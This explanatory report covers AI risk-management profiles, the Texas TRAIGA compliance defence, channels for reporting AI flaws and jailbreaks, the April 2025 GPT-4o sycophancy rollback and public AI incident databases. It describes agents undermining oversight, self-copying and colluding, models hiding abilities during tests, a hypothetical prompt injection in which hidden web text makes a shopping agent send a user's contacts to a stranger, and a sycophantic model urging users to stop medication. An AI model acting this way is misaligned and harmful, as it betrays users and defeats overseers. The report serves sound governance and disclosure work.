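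NIST's current revision of the framework will probably affect the profile too. The White House wants NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from the framework. Misinformation is central to the profile's entry on information integrity, and some of the profile's suggested actions call for demographically diverse teams.

NIST is also adding profiles. In April 2026 it published a concept note, an early outline, for one on AI in critical infrastructure.

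### What later profiles add

NIST wrote the Generative AI Profile for anyone who designs, develops or uses such systems. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley wrote a narrower profile, mainly for developers of the largest general-purpose models. The current version, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), incorporates actions from NIST's profile and adds an order of priority. The minimum steps for a developer include setting limits on the risk it will accept, checking them at every major decision on whether to proceed, and tracking serious risks that nobody can yet measure.

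The Berkeley profile covers some dangers that NIST's list of twelve omits, such as losing control of an AI system or a model hiding its abilities during a test. Its rule for dividing responsibility is that an organisation should take on a task if it has the information and ability to do it, or substantially more than others in the supply chain. Under this rule, the developer would test whether a model can help to make weapons, and the hospital would check the model's summaries. The profile does not provide all the guidance an application in a particular industry may need.

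Berkeley published a separate profile for AI agents in February 2026. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that the profile treats approaches centred on the model as inadequate for systems that make decisions independently. The profile covers the risks that agents will undermine oversight, copy themselves or collude with one another. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) accepts that these risks are real but objects that the proposed controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address". As the title suggests, an off switch gives little protection if the agent can change the rules that govern it.

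NIST's Cyber AI Profile applies the agency's Cybersecurity Framework to the risks and opportunities of AI. NIST intends organisations to use it with that framework and the AI Risk Management Framework. The profile was still a preliminary draft when KPMG's *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* (2026) described it in February.

In the same month, the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which covers many uses of AI within one sector, from customer service to lending. According to the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, it adapts NIST's framework to the operations, regulation and consumer protection of finance. It has 230 control objectives, about the same as the number of suggested actions in NIST's profile, but it is more specific about proof. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, a law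 firm's commentary, explains that many controls specify who is responsible and what evidence an auditor should expect to see. An institution first answers a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* describes how the controls are grouped by stage of adoption, so a small bank with one chatbot can start with fewer of them.

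### The Texas defence

A voluntary profile can gain legal weight when a legislature refers to it, as the Texas Legislature did in *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), part of a law known as TRAIGA that took effect on 1 January 2026. Among other things, the law forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or discriminate unlawfully. It applies to almost every company that does business in Texas and to all kinds of AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation*.

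The state's attorney general enforces the law, and individuals cannot sue under it. The attorney general must first notify the company, which has 60 days to correct the violation, document the correction and change its policies. If the company does not, a court can impose a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that could have been corrected, or $80,000 to $200,000 for one that could not. A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day.

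A defendant also escapes liability if it discovers the violation in one of four ways. Three of them require no risk framework:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system fail
- following guidelines from a state agency.

The fourth is an internal review, which counts only if the defendant "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk.

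Law firms have summarised this clause differently. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA* lists compliance with NIST's framework as a separate defence. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats it as a defence only for defendants who discover the violation themselves. The law's wording supports the second reading, since all four routes to the defence begin with the defendant discovering a violation. A company that followed the profile but never noticed the problem would not qualify.

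The defence may matter less than it appears. The ban on discrimination requires intent, which unequal results alone do not prove, so an employer whose screening tool disadvantages a group by accident may not need a defence. A company that learns of a violation from a complaint is protected whether or not it follows NIST's profile. The law doesn't define substantial compliance, which is difficult to judge for a list of more than 200 optional actions. Because the law refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, a revision by NIST would change the terms of the defence without a vote by the Texas legislature.

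A framework can also lose this legal weight. Colorado's original AI Act recognised NIST's framework as a basis for a defence, but the state repealed and replaced the act in 2026, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*.

Regulators can give a profile influence without any new law. KPMG expects regulators may use the Cyber AI Profile to judge whether a company took reasonable care over security. Lowenstein Sandler makes a similar point about state regulators and the financial framework.

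### Uptake and effect

Organisations may announce that they use a profile without changing any decisions, and the decisions they do change may not reduce harm. There is less evidence that profiles change decisions than that organisations announce using them, and even less that they reduce harm.

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* calls NIST's framework "widely adopted" but gives no figure, and notes that several US agencies refer to it. According to Lowenstein Sandler, more than 100 financial institutions helped develop Treasury's version, but this does not show that they follow it. A survey asking companies whether they "use" the framework would not tell us much either, since a company could truthfully answer yes whether it had adopted two of the suggested actions or two hundred.

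The guidance seems to have changed what some organisations require. Oregon's rule on user feedback cites NIST's subcategories, and Treasury turned the framework into controls that an auditor can check. These changes to written rules don't show whether anyone has delayed, altered or withdrawn an AI system as a result. Publishing guidance isn't enough to change practice. NIST had recommended estimating both the likelihood and the size of each harm since January 2023, but the GAO found in 2024 that federal agencies were leaving this step out.

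Barrett and colleagues tested their own guidance by applying it retrospectively to new foundation models. This kind of test can show whether the guidance is usable and where it is unclear, but not what the developers would have done differently if they had followed it from the start.

It is unproven whether profiles reduce harm. Proving it would require comparing outcomes, and NIST reports no such comparison in its profile. In its announcement, Treasury only predicts benefits from a framework introduced that day.

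The profile's effect would also be easy to measure badly. If the hospital recorded ten invented facts in the month before adopting the profile and forty in the month after, the model may have become worse, or staff may have started reporting more errors to follow the profile. The hospital could tell the difference by having doctors check a random sample of summaries against patients' records, using the same method before and after. It would also need to compare its results with those of a similar hospital that had not adopted the profile, since a better model or more staff could explain an improvement.

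### Are profiles just paperwork?

Critics argue that the suggested actions are too vague to constrain anyone, and NIST's phrasing partly supports this. Many actions begin with "establish policies" or "document", and an organisation can do either without making its system safer. Nobody has to submit evidence to NIST. Even *Mapping your AI risk landscape*, from the compliance company Speeki, warns of risk documents that organisations file and reopen only when something goes wrong.

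Defenders reply that a common vocabulary is valuable in itself. Treasury argues that inconsistent terms had made AI in finance harder to govern and supervise, and it published a lexicon alongside its framework. But later in 2026 the OCC issued its own lexicon for bank examiners, which used "super intelligence" where Treasury had written "AI".

The profiles also have the advantage of being free. A small organisation can use NIST's twelve risks as a checklist in an afternoon, and might discover that nobody has considered what happens when a supplier changes its model. Carrying out the actions in the profiles costs much more, particularly the testing and monitoring that are most likely to catch errors.

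The best reply to the charge of vagueness is that others can build firmer obligations on the profiles. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) matches NIST's profile item by item to a catalogue of controls. An auditor could use it to check that the hospital has set a limit for confabulation and that someone reviews the results, but not that the limit is low enough to protect patients. Contracts can go further. NIST suggests that buyers ask suppliers to notify them of serious incidents and to accept clear liability for them (GV-6.2-007). Once a supplier signs such a clause, the hospital can enforce it in court, even though the profile is voluntary.

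## How do problems found by users and outside researchers reach a developer?

A risk profile lists only the risks that somebody has noticed, and people outside the company often report the others. A user who receives dangerous advice may just press a feedback button, while a security researcher may spend weeks on an attack and then write instructions for reproducing it. Developers run several feedback channels because a single form is unlikely to suit both.

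### The main channels

Ratings are the quickest feedback for users to give. ChatGPT users can mark a response with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, but a thumbs-down alone doesn't show whether the answer was false, rude or dull, and a user who believes a false answer may give it a thumbs-up. *Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, mentions two further limits. The ratings it used apply to whole conversations rather than to single responses, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

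A report form collects more detail but takes more effort. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems and found that OpenAI's form for reporting harmful content has at least six required fields. Users can also write to customer support and explain the problem in their own words. Support staff also handle bills and lost passwords, so a safety problem may reach the right team only if someone recognises it and knows whom to tell.

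People affected by a decision can appeal it, usually to the deployer. In the benefits example, appeals exposed the fault with second-language claims, but the developer learned of it only because the agency reported it.

Developers can also analyse usage without waiting for a complaint. Anthropic's system Clio takes a batch of conversations, groups similar ones using a standard algorithm called k-means clustering, and has Claude label each group. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, explain that Clio is meant to find patterns of use that nobody thought to look for. They add that a collection of all chats gives different information from reports by people who think something went wrong. For example, a transcript may end before the user acts on bad advice, and a rejected job applicant may not appear in it at all.

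Security researchers can report faults through two channels borrowed from conventional software. A bug bounty pays outsiders who find a fault, and a vulnerability disclosure programme accepts reports without paying. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the published policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure programme and 8% gave only a contact address. The other 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Among companies that supply AI models, 8% had no such channel, compared with 68% of those selling platforms for data science and machine learning.

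### What developers will accept and pay for

A company may have a reporting channel but not want reports about its AI. Piao and colleagues found that only 48 of the 264 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI-specific problems in their policies. Those 48 were much more interested in some problems than others.

| Problem | Times policies included it | Times policies excluded it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
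| Prompt injection (an attacker's text that an AI system treats as an instruction) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (NIST's "confabulation") | 1 | 6 |

Companies gave several reasons for the exclusions. Google stated in its policy that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Meta excluded problems that researchers cannot reproduce consistently, and Amazon saw no clear security impact in some false or harmful answers.

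These are reasonable grounds for not paying a researcher who makes a chatbot swear. Google's first reason is much weaker when the jailbreak produces instructions for a weapon, because the people at risk are then outside the session. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from a public database and found that most of the incidents concerned unsafe content, while the policies concentrated on technical attacks. The database relies on submissions from journalists, users and researchers, so it may miss data thefts that nobody noticed. Even so, it is hard to see why a company would want no reports at all about its most common public failures.

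In March 2026, OpenAI widened what it accepts by launching a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause real harm but aren't security vulnerabilities in the usual sense (OpenAI, 2026). It covers attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's AI agent, and other harmful actions by agents. According to SecurityWeek, the top reward is $7,500 for a serious, consistently reproducible problem reported with recommended remedies.

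That programme still does not cover jailbreaks. OpenAI runs a private programme that pays for the most dangerous kind, a universal jailbreak, which defeats the safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made its private programme on biological risks permanent and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000.

Anthropic also has a private bounty for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2026 it added an unpaid but much more open channel for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, limited to its model Claude Fable 5. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) call OpenAI and Anthropic the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. They report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks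 from any disclosure programmes they have.

### One report from discovery to reply

Suppose a researcher finds that text hidden on a web page can make a shopping agent send its user's address book to a stranger. A retailer sells the agent, which runs on another company's model.

**Receipt.** The researcher first has to find out where to send the report. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know about the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of problem. In this case, the retailer and the model's developer may both need to know, and their forms will probably differ. Across the 12 systems in the comparison, forms ranged from seven fields, on OpenAI's form for security bugs, to 53, on a form from MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems. Only three of the 12 accepted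 anonymous reports.

**Sorting.** Staff then decide whether the report is within the programme's scope, whether it duplicates an earlier one, how serious it is and which team should handle it. OpenAI's safety and security teams can reroute reports to each other. Without such an arrangement, a report may go unhandled because the security team considers it a problem with the model's behaviour and the safety team considers it a software bug.

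The company also judges how serious the problem is, often by criteria it does not publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers have a motive to underrate jailbreaks, because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several large developers before release. Gleave reports that these developers listen but dispute how serious FAR.AI's findings are.

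An engineer then tries to reproduce the agent's misbehaviour. For attacks of this kind, OpenAI requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least half the time. Because a model's responses vary, an attack that meets this threshold can appear to miss it by chance. If an attack works half the time, there is a 38% chance that it will succeed four times or fewer in ten attempts.

Reports that lack details are more likely to fail. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the person accessed it (such as through a website or another company's product) and where the person is, which determines the applicable law. Most of the 12 forms had a field only for the model's name or left the rest to free text. If the retailer has switched to a newer model since the researcher's test, the engineer may try the wrong version, see nothing unusual and close the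 case.

The retailer could stop the agent from sending contacts without the user's approval. The model's developer could train the model to ignore instructions on web pages, but this might only make the attack less likely to succeed. Both would need to check that ordinary shopping still works and add the attack to their tests.

A weakness that a researcher finds in one company's agent may also exist in other companies' agents. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. The researcher would have to warn each company separately, and the first company's terms may not allow this.

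After reporting a problem, the researcher needs to know whether the company has accepted the report and fixed the fault, and when it is safe to publish. Piao and colleagues found that 65% of the policies that mentioned AI problems included commitments on response times, compared with 31% of the others. Some promised an answer within 90 days, and others only "as soon as possible". The study covered written policies, so it cannot show how often companies kept these promises.

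### Why user reports are a weak signal

Reports from ordinary users pose a different difficulty, because the company may receive very few genuine ones. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and one in 50,000 does harm. If users report 1% of those 200 harmful conversations, the company receives two genuine reports a day.

Users also report harmless conversations, perhaps because they pressed the wrong button, disliked a correct answer or resented a justified refusal. If one harmless conversation in 100,000 draws such a report, the company receives about 100 of them a day. Only two of its 102 daily reports, or about 2%, then concern real harm. Reviewers have to read about 50 reports to find one real case, and the other 198 harmful conversations go unreported.

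The company also could not rely on the total to detect a dangerous update. If a new version doubled the number of harmful conversations to 400, reports would rise from about 102 a day to 104. The daily total would typically vary by about ten in either direction by chance, so nobody would notice the change.

Adding a question such as "What happened as a result?" to the form might discourage reports from people who merely disliked an answer, and making the button more visible might encourage reports from people who were harmed. The table shows the effect of halving the irrelevant reports, raising the reporting rate for harm from 1% to 10%, or doing both.

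| Change | Genuine reports a day | Other reports a day | Share that is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 100 | 2% |
| Half as many irrelevant reports | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Users report 10% of harm | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| Both | 20 | 50 | 29% |

A more visible report button and extra questions can work against each other. The button is likely to attract more reports of every kind, and the questions may put off someone in distress.

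Reading a random sample of conversations doesn't depend on who chooses to report, but it works badly for rare harms. Suppose 200 of a company's 10 million daily conversations are harmful. Reviewers who read 1,000 random conversations a day would find a harmful one about every 50 days. If an automated filter first flagged 10,000 suspicious conversations a day, including half of the harmful ones, a random sample of 1,000 flagged conversations would contain about ten harmful ones. The company would still need to sample some conversations at random to find out what the filter misses, and both methods require someone to read private conversations.

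Clustering helps when many people report the same fault. Over 30 days, the company in the example would receive about 60 genuine reports and 3,000 others. If all 60 were about wrong doses of a children's medicine, and the rest were spread evenly over 300 subjects, the medicine group would be six times as large as any other. But if each of the 60 described a different fault, clustering would not separate them from the rest.

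Dai and colleagues make a broader case for combining reports. They argue that a pattern of bad experiences can justify action, even though any single one may be a fluke. They take as their example the US system for reporting vaccine side effects, whose staff look for side effects that people report unusually often. They contrast it with the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's complaints database. The bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from such patterns.

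Combining reports does not remove their biases. Dai and colleagues warn that some groups of people and some kinds of problem may generate more reports than others. If programmers file fifty complaints and elderly patients file none, the programmers may have had more problems, or they may have been more likely to know how to report them.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

In 2025, user feedback helped to expose a fault in a ChatGPT update and had probably helped to cause it. On 24 April, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Dai and colleagues report that it encouraged some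 users to stop taking their medication.

Part of the cause was how OpenAI had used ratings. In a training stage called reinforcement learning, the model writes responses and the company scores them with several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, safe or popular with users. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI concluded that the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards flattery.

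The update combined the use of ratings with changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account that OpenAI published first, attributes the fault to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

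Testing before release had given mixed results. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use, the small group of users who tried the new version appeared to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, thought that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the figures over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

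The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to training. If people reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well in both training and the test.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and spent the next two days watching early usage and other signals, including user feedback, while complaints spread on social media. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

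OpenAI's accounts do not say how many complaints it received or which channel mattered most. Dai and colleagues suspect that Twitter (now X) acted as a formal reporting system would, because likes and reposts showed that many people had the same problem. They say this was partly luck, since flattery affected almost everyone and made for funny screenshots. Posts about a fault that harms a small group may never spread so widely. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing severe mental health crises that they linked to long conversations with ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues saw no comparable public response from OpenAI, perhaps because those cases were more complicated and had no quick fix.

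OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, such as sycophancy or deception, as reasons to block a release, even without exact measurements.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its approval process and give more weight to testers' impressions.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model and comment before release.
- It would announce even minor updates and explain their known limitations.
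- It would give more weight in training to users' long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI still considers ratings useful for training, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, and the case does not show that companies should exclude them. But ratings recorded only whether people liked an answer, while the written complaints described what was wrong with it. A company that trains on ratings also needs at least one measure of quality that doesn't depend on them.

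### The 2025 proposal for reporting flaws

In 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by more than 30 researchers, proposed a general system for reporting AI flaws, including false answers and biased results as well as security holes. Its lead author, Shayne Longpre of MIT, described the existing arrangements as "a little bit of the Wild West", according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) describes the proposal's three parts.

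The first is a standard report form, with rules of good conduct for the people who use it. The form contains the details an engineer needs to reproduce a flaw and judge how urgent it is. The rules require researchers to protect privacy, avoid harming users and report responsibly.

The second is a safe harbour, a promise that a company will not punish or sue someone who tests its system in good faith. Many companies' terms of service discourage outsiders from probing their models, so a researcher who looks for dangerous answers could face a lawsuit or lose their account. The proposal calls for protection against both. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, current barriers lead many researchers not to report flaws at all, and others to tell only one of the developers affected.

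The third is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass reports between companies and keep a public record of known flaws and how developers responded. This would help because models with similar training data or designs often share flaws. Software security has had such a body since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. It receives reports, arranges fixes among the affected companies and publishes advisories once the fixes are ready.

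The last two parts face real objections. A company can't always tell a researcher from an attacker who claims to be one, so a safe harbour needs conditions, such as requiring researchers to stop testing once the flaw is clear and to report it promptly. A central store of unfixed flaws would attract criminals, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge in their later work on FLARE-AI.

FLARE-AI is that group's attempt to build part of the system, with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations. A person reporting a flaw first says whether it has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, FLARE-AI gives guidance on contacting the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise the person fills in six to 30 fields, depending on the case. The software turns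 the answers into a standard file that the person can download or send to several organisations at once. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, to reduce the risk of theft.

The flaw-reporting tool went online in July 2026 only as a demonstration. It can deliver reports to only a few organisations so far, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Its creators tested it with security researchers, who found confusing terms and missing options. The creators have left for later research whether it leads to more reports or faster handling.

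### What companies have adopted since

The three parts of the proposal have progressed unevenly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on FLARE-AI, but developers still use their own forms.

Safe harbours are more common, at least in written policies. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe-harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI problems, compared with 18% of the others. Some of these clauses may predate the proposal. They may also leave out the researchers who need them most. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that protection may not apply to jailbreaks when a company excludes jailbreaks from its programme.

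Confidentiality agreements are now a bigger point of dispute. Researchers who join OpenAI's or Anthropic's private bounties have to sign one, and Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws the company has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure. Some secrecy is sensible, because a published jailbreak could help someone build a weapon before the developer can block it. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the agreements are broader than this risk requires. A researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the others, and nobody outside can see how quickly the first company acted. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their findings in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, and notify governments and other affected developers at any time.

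Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks already works much like this. Anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other companies about the jailbreak. Anthropic set up the channel after the US government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of concerns about the model's cyber abilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why the cyber channel is so much more open than the one for weapons.

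Coordination between developers has advanced least. Anthropic has published a scale for grading the severity of cyber jailbreaks, which it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also arranged for its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to share information about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish figures on how much information members share. Neither arrangement gives an outside researcher a single place to report a flaw that affects every company.

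### Do people get answers?

Little public evidence exists on how often people use these channels or what happens to their reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe trying two companies' channels. At Google, they used the options inside the product, which were a thumbs-down rating that users can label and a form for reporting illegal content. Neither has a place to explain how a jailbreak works. They received no acknowledgement of the thumbs-down and had no way to track it, and the form carried a warning that sending it "does not guarantee that any action will be taken".

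The other, more serious attempt came in October 2025, when Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak. The message included redacted evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated response.

Two attempts are too few to show how often companies ignore reports, and the article argues for reform. xAI may also have acted on the email without replying. But a researcher who hears nothing cannot know whether the danger remains, and may conclude that a public post would work better. Google says it does not run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Even if fixes do take that long, Google could acknowledge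 a report on the day it arrives.

Developers publish little about the feedback they receive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Seven concern monitoring after release, including bug bounties, disclosure policies, safe harbours and incident reporting. One is whether the developer discloses both a way to send feedback and a summary of the main kinds of feedback it has received.

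The average score on these seven questions was 43%. IBM scored 100%, OpenAI 71%, Anthropic 57%, Google 43% and Meta 29%. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero. IBM therefore met the standard on feedback, and those four did not. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the service. For instance, a developer can earn the point for safe harbour by publishing its policy on legal action against researchers, even if the policy isn't generous.

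The average score on all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The fall may partly reflect changes to the index, because Wan and colleagues replaced more than half of the questions and made some of the others stricter. The new set omits an earlier question about appeals against a developer's enforcement of its usage policy. None of the seven monitoring questions covers how many reports a developer received, how many it confirmed or how long it took to reply, although these figures would show whether a reporting channel works.

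Outsiders can collect some of this information without a developer's help. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that gathers clinicians' comments on an AI tool for writing medical notes and the corrections they make. The hospital doesn't control the tool, but it can warn its staff about recurring errors and take the evidence to the supplier.

A group with no such commercial relationship has less influence. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube recommendations that people regretted watching. Together, the reports showed that the problem was worst for people who did not speak English, a pattern no single complaint could have revealed. YouTube responded in public but never disclosed whether it changed its algorithm.

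## Who records AI incidents, and what can the counts show?

Reports that users and researchers send to a developer usually stay inside the company. Anyone who wants to know how often AI causes harm across the industry has to turn to public databases, which draw mainly on news coverage. Three of them cover AI in general:

- The **AI Incident Database**, which the Responsible AI Collaborative curates, opened in 2020. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) names the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as one of its models.
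- The **AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor** belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries.
- The **AIAAIC Repository** takes its initials from "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies".

### Three definitions

The databases disagree about what an incident is, particularly when nobody was harmed.

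| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC Repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| An incident is | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated | An event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm | A sudden, publicly known event that amounts to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis and has done harm or could do so |
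| If no harm occurred | A near harm counts as an incident | A plausible harm counts as a "hazard", a separate category | A potential harm counts as an incident |
| Cases come from | Published sources that people submit | News articles | Sources that include public submissions |

Under the first definition, an incident need only be "alleged", so Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to record what sources claim without ruling on whether it is true. To decide whether AI was "implicated", editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The AI need not be the only cause, and deliberate misuse counts too.

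The database counts a near harm if a warehouse robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts its power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. In the second case, a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

AIAAIC's word "sudden" fits crashes and scandals better than slow harm. The benefits assistant's errors with second-language claimants, for example, built up over many months. The OECD's "series of events" would easily cover that case, but AIAAIC's definition might cover it only once the errors became news.

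Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared these definitions with those in recent laws, which are mostly narrower. They found that the definitions differ mainly on whether potential harm counts. They also list questions that no definition settles. For example, if a chatbot recommends the same wrong dose of a medicine to forty people, a database could reasonably count one incident or forty.

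### Finding and merging cases

One event can produce dozens of articles, so the AI Incident Database separates incidents (the events) from reports (the published sources that describe them). *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the database in which 3,805 reports cover 815 incidents, an average of nearly five reports per incident.

Human editors match new reports to existing incidents. Russo and colleagues give the example of an accident at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, where a machine punctured a can of bear repellent. One headline referred to 54 workers treated and another to 24 sent to hospital. An editor who reads both articles can see that they describe the same accident. Russo and colleagues built software that ranks existing incidents by similarity to a new report, so editors have fewer to check.

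A later lawsuit or regulator's decision about a recorded event becomes another report on that incident, not a new incident. Each event normally gets one record, but Atherton and McGregor allow a whole campaign, such as a series of scams, to have its own record alongside those for individual scams within it.

The OECD monitor is automated. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it works in five steps:

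1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same event and passes on the groups that concern AI.
2. Two language models from OpenAI read a summary of each event and classify it as an incident, a hazard or unrelated.
3. The models then classify the individual articles, and the most common answer among them can overrule the first label.
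4. Another model writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and its severity.
5. Software finds the ten most similar events already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new one belongs with any of them.

The OECD's monitor collects articles about an event for only four days. The OECD warns that articles published later are likely to appear as a separate event, so a long-running story may be counted more than once.

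### One event in three databases

In July 2025, users of the social network X shared examples of its chatbot, Grok, producing antisemitic language and praising Hitler. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that this followed an update that had relaxed the chatbot's safety filters. Grok's developer, xAI, removed the posts and temporarily suspended the chatbot's text replies.

An editor at the AI Incident Database would create one incident record with a cautiously worded title. They would list xAI as the developer and deployer, Grok as the system, and the narrowest group supported by the evidence as the harmed party. They could enter the suspension as a response. If someone sued xAI a year later, the editor would add news of the lawsuit to the same record.

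The OECD's result would depend on how the models classified the coverage. The event would be an incident if two of three articles described harm to a community and the third described only a danger. If two described only a danger, it would be a hazard and would be left out of any count of incidents. The monitor might list the lawsuit as a new event.

The case also fits AIAAIC's definition, since it was sudden, public and a crisis for the company. *Why We Need to Know More*, a 2022 inventory of database fields, lists the operator, sector, country and year among the details AIAAIC records. The AI Incident Database had more fields, including one for how autonomous the system was.

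Adding fields to incident records helps only if someone fills them in. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, some for the type of harm and some for the technical cause, because reasonable people may classify the same event differently. Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. A researcher who counts incidents by type of harm may therefore be counting only the labelled incidents.

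### The latest counts

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The annual figure was below 100 before 2022. The OECD monitor recorded a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. The OECD monitor averaged 326 incidents a month over six months.

Figures from later in 2026 are less precise. The AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents on 13 October 2025, and a snapshot in a May 2026 study held 1,365. Editors also add older events, so the 165 additional records are not a count for 2026, and the totals for 2024 and 2025 may still change. The OECD's methodology page gives two averages, about 10 and about 30 incidents and hazards a day, or roughly 300 and 900 a month. Stanford HAI's monthly figures leave out hazards, which may explain some of the gap.

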